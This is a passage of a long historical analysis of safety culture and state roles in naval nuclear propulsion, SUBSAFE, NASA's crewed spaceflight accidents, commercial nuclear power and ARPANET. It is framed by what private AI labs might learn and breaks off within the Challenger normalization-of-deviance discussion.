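# State involvement and safety culture in nuclear, space and computing programs, and what private AI labs can take from them

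## What safety culture means and the roles the state has played

Since the Second World War, the United States government has been involved in most of the country's dangerous new technologies. It has owned some, bought others from contractors, paid for research, regulated private industries and given them political support. Safety records vary widely between programs. The Navy reports no reactor accidents since its first nuclear submarine put to sea in 1955, whereas NASA, the civilian space agency, lost seventeen astronauts in accidents in 1967, 1986 and 2003. In 1979, part of a commercial reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, injuring no one. Engineers, sociologists and official investigators still disagree about why the records differ and how much state ownership affected them.

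The question of the state's role has come up again because private firms such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build the most capable AI systems. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) pointed out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the state had a larger role in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a government program like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop AI that matches people at every intellectual task. Whether such a program would be safer than private development depends partly on what made the older programs safe or unsafe.

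### The term and its origin

In everyday use, "safety culture" means the shared habits, beliefs and rules that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety when it conflicts with cost, speed or output.

The term "safety culture" entered the technical literature through the inquiries into Chernobyl, the Soviet power station in Ukraine where a reactor exploded during a test on 26 April 1986. Later that year, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, used the term in a summary of the accident. As the term spread, readers asked what it meant, and the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that, "as an overriding priority", gives safety issues at a nuclear plant "the attention warranted by their significance".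 The IAEA kept that wording in its 2022 glossary, except that "protection and safety" replaced "nuclear plant safety".

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) credits the group that wrote it with coining the term. That is nearly right, but *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009) cites newspapers using it after the December 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. From the start, the phrase could be used to blame others. A spokesman for American chemical manufacturers told the press that "safety culture" differed between countries and that Americans could hardly enforce theirs on anyone else. Eight months after Bhopal, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident. Federal inspectors, who had earlier found that plant in good order, now cited it for hundreds of longstanding violations.

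The definition is also easy to agree with. The IAEA group expected every manager who read it to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of more than a hundred questions that ask for evidence, such as whether anyone can name a case in which a person's attitude to safety decided a promotion, how often production interferes with scheduled training, and whether the regulator's budget has kept up with inflation. These questions are useful, but they don't remove the main difficulty in the definition, which is the word "significance". Someone on shift has to judge how much an anomaly matters, usually with incomplete information. The anthropologist Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants, called that judgment "the crux of the quandary", in a passage quoted by Silbey.

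### What people believe and what the structure lets them do

The IAEA group divided safety culture into two parts. The first is the framework, which is management's responsibility: clear lines of authority, enough experienced staff, pay that does not depend on output alone and, in large organizations, an independent internal unit that oversees safety and reports to senior managers. The second is the attitude of staff, from whom the group wanted a questioning mind, care with procedures and a readiness to share what they know. Later disputes are largely about which part actually makes an organization safe.

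Either part can be missing while the other looks healthy. After the Space Shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA officials told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* that this picture "did not reflect reality" and that the Shuttle program's own safety staff had frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do it. Three Mile Island had the opposite problem. In its review of reactor accidents, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes an industry with extensive rules whose operators sometimes wrongly believed that a plant was safe as long as it met the formal requirements.

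In 1986 the IAEA's advisory group largely accepted the Soviet account of Chernobyl, which blamed the operators. Six years later, after seeing more documents, it put less of the blame on them. The reactor's control rods had a design fault. When operators inserted them from the fully withdrawn position, the rods at first increased the nuclear reaction in the lower part of the core instead of damping it. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered this in 1983, but nobody corrected it. The Chernobyl staff also did not know the nature and causes of a 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type in Leningrad. The group still thought some of the operators' decisions were very bad, above all their changes to the test procedure on the spot. But it now found a deficient safety culture among the designers and regulators too, and a regulatory regime too weak to resist pressure for production.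 The Soviet state owned, ran and regulated the entire industry, so state ownership does not by itself guarantee safety.

Silbey worries that talk of culture tends to focus on the people with the least power, and her best example comes from private industry. In March 2005 an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP surveyed its workers' attitudes and named fatigue as one of the root causes. An independent panel agreed that the workers were tired, and found that managers had been meeting production needs with routine overtime instead of hiring. The company had also been reassured by falling rates of personal injury, such as slips and falls, which are a poor guide to the risk of a refinery explosion.

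The Australian sociologist Hopkins, in *Organising for Safety*, goes further and argues that an organization's structure is the source of its culture, so he thinks campaigns to change employees' attitudes seldom work. Three Mile Island partly counts against this view, because there were plenty of rules there but too little thought. A rule book is only a limited form of structure, though, and does little to establish who can overrule whom. If Hopkins is even half right, an organization that wants to match another's safety record has to copy how it distributes power, as well as its training courses and slogans. Some of that power may be available only to governments.

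### The roles a state can take

The state's simplest role is as owner and operator, employing the people who run the machine. It can delay a launch or a sailing without losing a customer, but it also sets its own deadlines and judges its own work. As a customer, the state directs contractors, who build to its specification. Its power over safety then depends on what the contract requires, what its inspectors can see and whether it accepts delivery. As a funder of research, the state chooses people and problems but mostly lets the researchers decide how to do the work. Its usual sanction is to withdraw funding.

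A regulator licenses and inspects plants and can order them to shut, but it does not build or buy anything itself. The IAEA group wanted governments to give regulators enough staff, money and legal power, and to protect them from undue interference, while leaving the primary responsibility for safety with the operator. Under this arrangement, a regulator can punish a careless company but cannot run its plant.

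A state's role in promoting an industry, through subsidies and political backing, conflicts with its role in regulating it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until Congress split the agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975.

The state can also insure companies against accidents or limit what they owe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped reactor owners' liability for an accident and committed government money to cover part of the cost. This role gets less attention than the others, and it directly affects safety because whoever pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Silbey recalls that fire insurers, trying to cut their losses, formed the first fire departments and the laboratory that certifies household appliances. A cap on liability weakens that incentive, but in return the government got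 an industry that private insurers were unwilling to cover alone.

A government usually holds several of these roles at once. Two of the five cases below may be unfamiliar. Commercial crew flights are trips to the International Space Station that NASA buys from companies that own and operate the spacecraft. ARPANET, begun in 1969 and sponsored by the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, was the experimental computer network that grew into the internet.

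| Program | The state's role | Who did the work | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Owner, operator, customer and its own regulator | Private firms built the reactors; Navy crews run them | The director of Naval Reactors |
| Apollo and the Shuttle | Owner, operator and customer | Contractors built the craft and did much of the ground work; NASA ran the missions | NASA's managers; by NASA's account of the Shuttle, any employee |
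| Commercial crew flights | Customer for a service; licenser of launches | SpaceX and Boeing | The company; NASA, by refusing to certify the craft or to put its astronauts aboard |
| Commercial nuclear power | Regulator, promoter, research funder and limiter of liability | Utilities, most of them private, and private reactor makers | The utility; the NRC, by order |
| ARPANET | Research funder, and later a user | The firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, with universities and laboratories | The sponsoring agency, by withdrawing money or access |

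Private firms did a large share of the work in every row of the table, including the two programs that people usually think of as purely governmental. "State or private" is therefore a rough way to sort the cases. The last column separates them better, though a formal power to stop the work matters only as far as its holder is willing to use it.

### Safety and security

ARPANET fits the table less well than the other four because it raised concerns about security rather than physical accidents. From the 1960s on, concerns about shared computers were mostly about intruders and misuse, with someone reading, altering or destroying information without permission. The IAEA glossary links security to intentional acts and safety to harm whatever the cause, but it does not draw an exact line between them. Some measures, such as control over who may enter a plant, serve both.

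The distinction matters because it changes what anyone can calculate. A common way to express a risk is as an expected loss:

R = Σ pᵢCᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of a particular chain of events and Cᵢ is a measure of the harm it would do. The analyst multiplies the two for each chain and adds up the results. The IAEA warns that adding together scenarios of very different severity is controversial, since a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can have the same value. In safety work, the probabilities often come from counts or models of random failures. For example, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that the type of relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had failed in eleven other cases. Someone who had collected the reports could have estimated a rate. Intruders, however, look for the weakest point and change their plans when the defenders repair it, so the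 IAEA considers likelihoods in security very unlikely to be quantifiable.

Comparing a computer network with a reactor program therefore has limits. Everyone knows when a spacecraft breaks up, but a competent intruder may leave no trace. A short list of known break-ins can mean good defenses or poor detection, and ARPANET has no accident count comparable to the Navy's. The remedies also differ, because reactor operators get safer by telling one another about their failures, while security staff often have reason to keep a weakness secret, at least until somebody has fixed it. The IAEA group urged governments to encourage reactor operators to share their failures across borders. ARPANET is good evidence about how a sponsor's purposes shape what engineers build, but it offers very little evidence about how to prevent physical accidents.

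### Six explanations

Six explanations for the differences between these programs have serious backers. Admirers of Hyman Rickover, the admiral who founded Naval Reactors, credit a single expert office inside the state with lasting control over design, training and operation. Investigators of NASA's accidents stress independence within a state program, so that the people who set technical requirements and grant waivers (formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement) do not answer to the manager responsible for cost and schedule. Others credit the type of contract, since a firm that recovers its costs plus a set fee gains nothing by cutting corners, while a firm on a fixed price keeps whatever it saves. The usual account of commercial nuclear power is that after Three Mile Island the utilities saw that an accident at one plant could ruin them all, and began to inspect one another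 with the NRC's backing. The history of ARPANET and military computing suggests that the state gets the protection its own agencies need as users and seldom pays for more. Finally, the sociologist Charles Perrow held that some complex, tightly linked systems will have serious accidents however well anyone runs them.

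## Naval Reactors and the case for one expert authority inside the state

The explanation that credits a single expert office is supported by the longest accident-free record. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for every reactor that powers a US warship, from research to disposal. Hyman Rickover, a Navy electrical engineer, founded it in 1948 and directed it for 34 years. By 2003 the Navy had operated 27 reactor designs in 210 ships for more than 5,400 reactor-years (one reactor in service for one year) without a reactor accident.

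Much of what outsiders know about the office's methods comes from NASA (2003), a report by a team that NASA sent to learn from the Navy's submarine programs six months before it lost *Columbia*. The team worked from briefings and one training session provided by Naval Reactors, and one of the office's officials helped check the description. The report is reliable on how the system is supposed to work, but evidence on how often the system falls short has to come from elsewhere.

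The other main source is *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (Rickover, 1979), his testimony to a House subcommittee eight weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island. He declined to judge the accident before the facts were in, and he said his own program had no gimmick. An admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept breaking down had once asked him for just one procedure, for identifying faulty equipment, and it did not solve the problem. Rickover said that every element of his program depended on the others, and that nobody could keep the ones they liked and discard those that were "too hard". This makes his case difficult to test, because a supporter can blame any failed imitation on a missing element.

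### One person to point at

Responsibility for nuclear propulsion was at first split between two agencies. The Navy owned the ships, and the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, controlled the laboratories and reactor development. Rickover thought the work would fail if the Navy and the Commission put different officials in charge of it, or if separate people ran research, construction, training and repair. He believed that when responsibility was shared, nobody was responsible, and he compared this to Thomas Nast's cartoon of the Tweed Ring, the corrupt politicians of nineteenth-century New York, who stand in a circle, each pointing a thumb at his neighbor. He therefore held both posts himself, running the program for the Navy and for the Commission.

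The dual post also protected Rickover. Yang writes in *Rickover's Lessons* that when the Commission refused him something, he could reply that the Navy gave it priority, and that he could likewise cite the Commission's priorities to the Navy. Yang works on industrial policy and admires Rickover, but Rickover's own testimony is consistent with this account. He told the subcommittee that Congress had supported him fully for more than thirty years and that he had "not had such consistent support" from the Navy or the Defense Department. So part of his authority came from patrons outside his own chain of command. Many government programs are run by experts who have no such patrons.

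Rickover retired at the end of January 1982, and the next day President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which preserved the office's structure. Congress later wrote it into law. A four-star admiral directs the office for eight years, the longest set term in the US military, and has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy on nuclear matters. The director also holds a post in the Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's part of the work. With such a long term, a director who approves a doubtful repair will probably still be in charge if it fails. Naval Reactors also expects its engineers to take responsibility for their decisions for the rest of their careers. Directors can still leave early, as Admiral John Richardson did when he took over in 2012 and left after three years to lead the Navy.

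Putting this much power in one office removes the usual protection against a bad decision at the top. The director controls the technical requirements, supervises the laboratories, approves the designs and personally authorizes each new reactor's first start. NRC staff and a committee of outside reactor experts review every new class of reactor, and Congress's auditors have sometimes investigated, but NASA found no other regular outside review of reactor safety. The arrangement depends heavily on a competent, honest director and on staff who will challenge the director's decisions.

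### A customer that understands the work

Naval Reactors is small for what it does. In 2003 its headquarters had about 380 people, 300 of them engineers, and was responsible for 103 reactors. Twenty-five section heads reported directly to the director and generally had no more than two technical levels below them. Everyone in the management hierarchy, including the head of public communications, had technical training in nuclear engineering or a related field. In testimony, Rickover scorned the idea that a management degree equips someone to run any program, "including the presidency, Congress, or the Vatican", and said that he turned good engineers into managers.

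Another 240 people worked in field offices at the laboratories, shipyards and contractors' plants. Field staff make unannounced visits during any of a shipyard's three daily shifts and can stop an unsafe operation on the spot. Senior headquarters staff run these offices and often return to Washington to fill the top posts, so the people who write the requirements have usually seen them applied in the field. Rickover worried that contractors would win his representatives over. According to Yang, he forbade one of them to dine with contractors and added, "You're not even to let your dogs get friendly with their dogs".

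Two laboratories, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls in upstate New York, do the design work. The government owns them, private firms operate them, and they work only on naval reactors. Rickover at first relied on Argonne, a general-purpose national laboratory, but then set up Bettis under Westinghouse and moved the work there in stages. According to an account from the Naval Submarine League, he did so because Argonne lacked the industrial experience for the job and would not accept technical direction from Naval Reactors. For each new reactor, one laboratory leads the design while the other contributes ideas and reviews the result, so the office can use one to check the other.

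The early history of zirconium is probably the best argument for a customer with this much expertise. Rickover wanted the metal to encase reactor fuel because it withstands heat and lets neutrons through. Yang writes that in 1949 all the purified zirconium in existence would have filled a shoebox. The Atomic Energy Commission invited companies to bid for a production contract, but they could not scale up. A year later Rickover got permission to have Bettis make it, worked out the process with the federal Bureau of Mines, and only then opened the business to bidders.

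The firms that run the laboratories, and a third that buys equipment, have cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts with no bonuses, so they gain nothing by cutting corners. The makers of key components typically work at a fixed price and could gain by cutting them. The Navy has evidently managed with both kinds of contract by using detailed specifications and having inspectors watch the critical processes.

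Information also reaches the director through few intermediaries. The heads of the field offices and contracting firms each speak privately with the director and write to the director at least every two weeks. Captains of nuclear ships write every three months, or monthly while their ships are under maintenance. Anyone who writes from a laboratory or field office must also discuss the subject with the headquarters engineer responsible for it, so the letters don't bypass that engineer.

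Critics can reasonably answer that all this is easy for an organization with one customer and no competitors. Several suppliers depend on the nuclear Navy for much of their business, and friendly congressional committees protected the budget. Even so, the Navy often pressed Rickover to thin the radiation shielding so that new submarines could be smaller and lighter. He calculated that removing 100 tons of shielding from a typical submarine would make it two percent lighter and raise the crew's exposure tenfold, and he refused. A commercial firm can make the same calculation, but it may lack someone who can refuse and still have a job the following year. A drawback of the program's protected position was that nobody outside it could easily test whether a less cautious office would have given the Navy better submarines at the same level of safety.

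### Reactors that give the crew time

Rickover's engineering was deliberately conservative. He cooled his reactors with high-purity ordinary water, whose properties engineers already knew well. He designed for the worst credible conditions instead of average ones, and he provided spare equipment so that one failure would neither damage the reactor nor shut it down. The plant had to absorb expected disturbances without immediate action by the operators. The Navy built a working prototype on land and put it through those disturbances before a crew went to sea with the same design. He argued that caution had to come first because a design that starts with thin margins needs extra systems to compensate, and these make it less reliable.

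He also kept automatic control to a minimum and relied on trained operators, so safety depends heavily on what the operators can see. At Three Mile Island, more than 50 alarms were active before the accident began, and about 100 more came on at its onset. NASA found that naval designers allow only alarms that call for a response. NASA also found that crews do not routinely run a plant with an uncorrected alarm, and that they must tell the captain about any unexpected alarm they cannot clear.

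Some of Naval Reactors' safety record may be due to the technology rather than the organization. NASA thought the comparison with spaceflight uneven because naval reactors have wide margins and their failures are unlikely to lead quickly to major damage, whereas a failure on the Shuttle, or in another part of a submarine, can quickly become a catastrophe. The Navy has also had decades to refine one basic type of reactor. But the technology was not mature when the record began. In the late 1940s there were no standards, design guides or codes for such a plant, so Rickover's staff had to develop them. Warship reactors also have to survive battle shock far greater than the earthquake loads that civilian plants are built for, and to change power much faster. The type matured partly because Rickover kept turning down alternatives. He said every proposal he saw for a smaller, lighter and cheaper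 reactor gave up sound engineering for theoretical performance. An organization whose purpose is to build something new every year could not go very far in rejecting new designs.

### Interviews, examinations and other people's accidents

Rickover made the final decision on every officer who applied to operate a reactor, interviewing each candidate himself after several of his senior staff had done so. He sometimes used bizarre methods, and was known for seating people in a chair with shortened front legs to see how they coped. Senior naval officers asked him for years to drop the interviews and accept anyone who met a published academic standard. He replied that grades had lost much of their meaning, and that some people who could pass the course could not take charge of a reactor under trying conditions. His successors kept the interviews, and in 2003 the director still saw every officer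 candidate and every engineer being considered for headquarters.

New engineers at headquarters spend six months at a school at Bettis. Ships' operators train for about a year, half of it in class and half on a working plant on land, and then qualify again on their own ship. They must requalify every two years, and on most ships they take written tests at least monthly. An outside board examines each ship's engineering department once a year.

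Naval Reactors has no reactor accident of its own to study, so it teaches from accidents elsewhere. Its courses cover Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho where an accident killed three operators in 1961. On 15 May 2003, three and a half months after the loss of *Columbia*, fifteen senior NASA managers attended a three-hour Navy seminar on the 1986 loss of NASA's own shuttle *Challenger*. It was the 143rd session of a seminar that the Knolls laboratory had given to more than 5,000 people since 1996. An instructor explains how the seals in the booster rocket failed and reviews the events leading up to the launch. The group then discusses them, drawing partly on a book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan.

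The instructors stress that managers must seek out minority opinions, since tolerating them isn't enough. Under Naval Reactors' rules, when nobody disagrees with a proposal, management must still make sure that someone examines it critically. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director at the time, said he was uncomfortable making an important decision if he had heard no differing views. Rickover wanted his staff to be able to argue the opposing case as forcefully as their own, and to do it in writing, because writing exposes weak points that people miss in conversation.

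### From a fault at sea to a decision

Suppose a submarine's crew finds a valve in the reactor's cooling system closing more slowly than it should. Even if nothing has broken, the crew must report the valve if it departs from expected performance, as they must report errors in procedure and even some failures of training. The people involved meet quickly to establish what happened, not to assign blame. The ship's report sorts the causes under procedures, material, personnel or design and proposes a way to prevent a repeat. Headquarters engineers review the proposal, and copies go to the director and to other ships and sites in the program.

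Most incident reports to Naval Reactors are trivial, but the office wants them anyway. It pictures problems as a pyramid, with many small deficiencies at the base and a reactor accident at the tip, and tries to correct them near the base. Future captains hear one lecturer discuss megacuries of radioactivity and then another discuss picocuries, a unit a billion billion times smaller. After a serious incident, the captain has to write to the director personally.

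If the valve needs a new design or procedure, a laboratory prepares a recommendation. The laboratory must not ask headquarters for its view first, because headquarters wants the laboratory's own judgment. Specialists inside the laboratory review the draft, and the recommendation must include any dissent and the reasons for not following it. If the dissent concerns reactor safety, the dissenters get to discuss it with the laboratory's general manager. Copies of the recommendation go to everyone with an interest, including people at the other contractors.

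At headquarters the matter goes to one engineer, who is responsible for that kind of component and may be quite junior. The engineer collects comments, consults more experienced colleagues, often goes back to the laboratory several times, and then writes the reply. The letter then circulates within headquarters to a list of people who must concur, a step the office calls "tissuing" after the thin copy paper of Rickover's day. For the valve, the list would include the component section, the fluid systems section and the project officer for the class of ship. Anyone who receives a copy only for information can ask to join the list.

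Each person who concurs has to be satisfied that the action is sound in their own discipline and suitable overall, so an electrical specialist who thinks the letter gets the plumbing wrong cannot sign without saying so. Engineers who cannot agree take the dispute to their section heads, and if that fails, the objectors write a dissent. The director then hears both sides and either decides or orders more analysis. The director also receives a pink copy when the letter first circulates and can put it on hold by asking a question. Rickover took the pinks home at night, including drafts. When his managers protested that they could not keep up with everything their own staff wrote, he told them it was up to them to know at least as much about their shops as he did.

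Fleet officers on shore duty review any substantial change to what operators do, and a ship may try a new procedure before the others adopt it. If the letter changes much along the way, its author must go back to those who have already agreed. Even after headquarters has decided, the laboratory or shipyard that receives the order is expected to raise any technical objection. Nobody may take an action by email. Urgent repairs have a faster route, but it is also in writing and includes all the required reviews.

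Most commercial firms would find this too slow, but it gives the Navy a signed record of who agreed to each change and who did not. Many of those people will still be working in the same office in ten years.

### Two ways to check the work

Naval Reactors has no separate safety office. Its closest equivalent is a reactor safety section, whose head is one of the 25 people who report to the director. The head has no equipment to deliver and therefore little reason to trade safety against cost. The section reviews proposals and runs the analyses that show how a design protects the public, but it has no special veto. A dispute over safety goes up to the director like any other technical dispute.

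The office reasons that a separate safety department would let everyone else stop worrying about safety. Outside review does not reduce the responsibility of the engineer who writes the letter or of that engineer's section head. The safety rules are part of the requirements, so a project officer has no separate safety rulebook to bargain over. The project officer, who manages a ship's cost and schedule, is also only one of the people who must agree to the letter. Even without a safety department, field staff inspect work every day, committees at both laboratories review safety questions outside the normal line of management, and headquarters audits the sites. The engineer responsible for a requirement joins the audit to see whether people are meeting it, instead of sending an auditor with a checklist.

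The nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank on a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry thought it most likely that a pipe joint in the engine room had failed, that the spray had shorted out electrical equipment and that the reactor had then shut down automatically. Without propulsion the crew could not drive the boat upward, and ice probably blocked the air lines when they tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks. At least one analyst of the underwater sound recordings has since argued that an electrical fault stopped the reactor before any major flooding. Naval Reactors afterward changed its procedures so that crews could recover power faster, and the loss also led to changes in the rest of the submarine. A tally of reactor accidents leaves out the *Thresher* because there was no nuclear accident, although on either account the reactor's shutdown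 contributed to the crew's deaths.

Two months after the sinking, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a program limited to keeping seawater out of submarines and making sure they can surface if it gets in. An earlier report, NASA (2002), describes how the program divides authority. A chief engineer at the Navy's shipbuilding command is the technical authority, who owns the requirements and must approve any change or waiver. A different office audits shipyards and contractors for compliance. The program manager, who is responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule, controls neither office. An uncertified submarine cannot operate freely, which NASA thought made the program fairly immune to budget pressure.

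| | Naval Reactors | SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Reactor accident | Flooding, and failure to surface afterward |
| Who owns the requirements | Technical sections under the director | The shipbuilding command's chief engineer |
| Who checks compliance | Field offices and headquarters audits, under the same director | A separate audit office |
| Where a dispute ends | With the director | With senior officials above both the program manager and the chief engineer |
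| Record | No reactor accident since the first prototype ran in 1953 | No certified submarine lost since 1963 |

By the Navy's count, it lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not received full SUBSAFE certification. After shipyard incidents in the mid-1980s suggested that people had lost their focus on safety, a senior group reviewed the SUBSAFE program from 1986 to 1988. Headquarters staff now take annual training in which they watch a film about the *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

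The Navy has had good results from two opposite approaches to who should check the work. NASA judged that Naval Reactors, in formal structure, looked more like the Shuttle program than like SUBSAFE, because both settled technical disputes within their own chain of command. In the Shuttle program, however, the program manager could overrule the engineers, who could only appeal to someone higher up, and managers routinely signed waivers because many requirements were closer to goals. Neither Navy program lets a program manager set aside a requirement alone, and both write requirements that they expect people to meet. Both also have thorough audits and a long institutional memory. On this evidence, whether anyone with a deadline can overrule the checkers matters more than whether the checkers sit in a separate office. The *Columbia* investigators reached a similar conclusion about NASA the same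 year.

### Misconduct, secrecy and life after Rickover

Rickover's career shows the danger of giving one person this much freedom. In 1985, after a contractor's records came to light, the Navy found that the submarine builder General Dynamics had given him gifts worth more than $67,000 over sixteen years, including jewelry. Navy Secretary John Lehman censured him. Rickover said the gifts had never affected his decisions, and his long public fight with General Dynamics over cost claims makes that believable. But he had broken the rule he imposed on his representatives, whose dogs were not even allowed to mix with contractors' dogs, and nobody in his organization had stopped him. Lehman had already ended his career by then. In July 1981, during sea trials of the submarine *La Jolla*, the crew lost control of the boat's depth in a test that Rickover, then 81, was directing himself. He later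 told a congressional committee that Lehman wanted him out within three to six months.

The record suggests that the system did not decay after Rickover left in 1982, as it should have if it had depended on his personality. In May 1979 he counted just over 1,800 reactor-years of operation, so about two-thirds of the 5,400 that the Navy had reached by 2003 came after his testimony, nearly all of it under his successors. The total has now passed 7,000 reactor-years and 170 million miles, still with no reactor accident by the Navy's account. How much a record of zero accidents can prove is partly a statistical question, but this one was not achieved under Rickover alone.

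Secrecy makes the claim harder to check, since most of the technical requirements are classified and the Navy decides what counts as a reactor accident. Outsiders have examined the program closely once, in the early 1990s, when the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, spent fourteen months reviewing its laboratories and land-based prototype reactors with full access to staff and records. The auditors read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports in the prototypes' history and found that they typically described insignificant events, such as blown fuses, loose connections and procedural mistakes during training. They told a House panel that they had found no significant deficiencies. This is strong evidence of a culture of reporting small problems, although it comes from sites on land and not from ships on patrol.

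Some sailors have not met the program's standards. In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped required checks of the reactor's water chemistry and forged the records, and it removed the captain. In 2014 it disclosed that instructors at a nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had been sharing answers to the examination that qualified them to supervise reactor operations. The cheating had gone on for at least seven years, and the Navy expelled 34 sailors from the program. The program relies heavily on examinations, but its audits had missed the cheating, which came to light because a sailor who was offered the answers reported it.

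## NASA from Apollo 1 to Columbia and the case for independent safety authority

NASA had several of the Navy's advantages. It belonged to the state, employed thousands of engineers and had no rival to undercut it on price. It still lost two Space Shuttles, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the second loss to many of the same organizational faults as the first. It concludes that government engineers cannot protect a program when the people who judge its risks depend on that program for their budgets and standing. The report makes the fullest case for this view, and it follows NASA's attempts over forty years to set up a safety office.

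### Who paid for the safety checks

In the early 1960s NASA had a headquarters office for reliability and quality, but the human spaceflight program paid for it, and by 1963 it was gone from the organization chart. For the next few years each program's contractors and the project offices at three NASA centers assessed risks themselves, an arrangement the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called a "loose federation".

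On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were inside their Apollo capsule for a test on the launch pad in Florida. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure. At about 6:31 p.m. the crew reported a fire, and less than 20 seconds later flames burst out of the spacecraft. All three died before they could open the hatch. NASA's deputy administrator convened the review board, which blamed the fire solely on poor engineering practice, according to the historian Alexander Brown's essay in *NASA Cultures* (2006).

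Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to watch the programs from outside. The panel's senior advisers review NASA's safety studies and operating plans, and Congress allowed no more than four of its nine members to be NASA employees. Congress also told NASA to open separate safety offices at headquarters and at each human spaceflight center. The panel could advise but not stop a flight, and the new offices' funding was tied to the programs they were supposed to oversee.

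That arrangement lasted until 28 January 1986, when *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch and its crew of seven died. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers to investigate. It found that hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. It also described a "silent" safety system, which had failed to track trends and had taken no part in critical discussions. The Rogers Commission recommended a new safety office, independent of the programs, whose head would report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA opened the office a month later but didn't give it that authority, and each center kept its own safety staff.

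In 1990 the General Accounting Office found that the centers' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and it recommended central funding. NASA had still not adopted this by 2003. Each program decided how much safety work to buy from a center, so a manager who was short of money could buy less. At Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official held four safety posts, which covered the center, the Shuttle program and headquarters. This official ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch, and so had to give an independent opinion of work they had done for the program.

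In 1999, after several close calls, NASA asked an outside team to examine the Shuttle. The team warned that managers were using past success to justify greater risk and that the safety organization was not independent enough. Past success was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The Shuttle flew 87 missions safely between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, but if each flight had a 2 percent chance of disaster, a run that long would still happen about one time in six (0.98⁸⁷ ≈ 0.17).

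### The night before Challenger

The forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was colder than for any earlier flight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, feared what the cold would do to the O-rings. The evening before the launch, 34 people joined a conference call from Thiokol, the launch site and Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. The engineers recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit.

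The Thiokol engineers had some evidence about the effect of cold on the joints. A year earlier a Shuttle had launched after three unusually cold nights on the pad, and when it came back engineers found that hot gas had eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the backup. They realized in 1985 that they needed proper data on temperature, but the work was repeatedly delayed because such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he knew the cold was "away from goodness" but "had no data to quantify it".

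Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, repeatedly challenged Thiokol's recommendation against launching, using the company's own reasons for approving earlier flights. He asked at one point, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, where a senior vice president told them to take off their engineering hats and put on their management hats. Only the managers voted, and the company came back on the line to recommend launching. When someone at Marshall asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Engineers who still objected later testified that the managers' authority had intimidated them, that they were used to letting managers decide, and that they did not have the numbers to press their case. No safety official took part in the call, because nobody had thought to invite one.

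The Rogers Commission found that on the night before Challenger's launch, NASA wanted Thiokol to show that it was unsafe to fly, when normally a contractor had to show that it was safe. Although Thiokol was formally separate from NASA, the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds "to accommodate a major customer".

### How a known fault became acceptable

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote a book about the Challenger launch decision, argues in her chapter of *NASA Cultures* that managers and engineers had gradually come to see the fault as normal. She calls this the normalization of deviance. She rejects the simpler explanation that managers under pressure knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette, but Vaughan thinks the comparison is wrong because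 a person playing Russian roulette knows that the gun may be loaded.

The Shuttle booster's design did not allow hot gas to erode the O-rings at all, but on the second flight it did. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the joint could survive worse and approved the next flight. That decision set a precedent. Later damage within the calculated limit seemed to confirm that they understood the joint, and when worse damage came, they analyzed it and widened the limit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this growing body of accepted experience to an elastic waistband. NASA had once listed the joint among the parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the Shuttle. Officials later moved it to a lower category on the grounds that it had a second O-ring, and a month before the *Challenger* accident they marked the problem closed in the tracking system.

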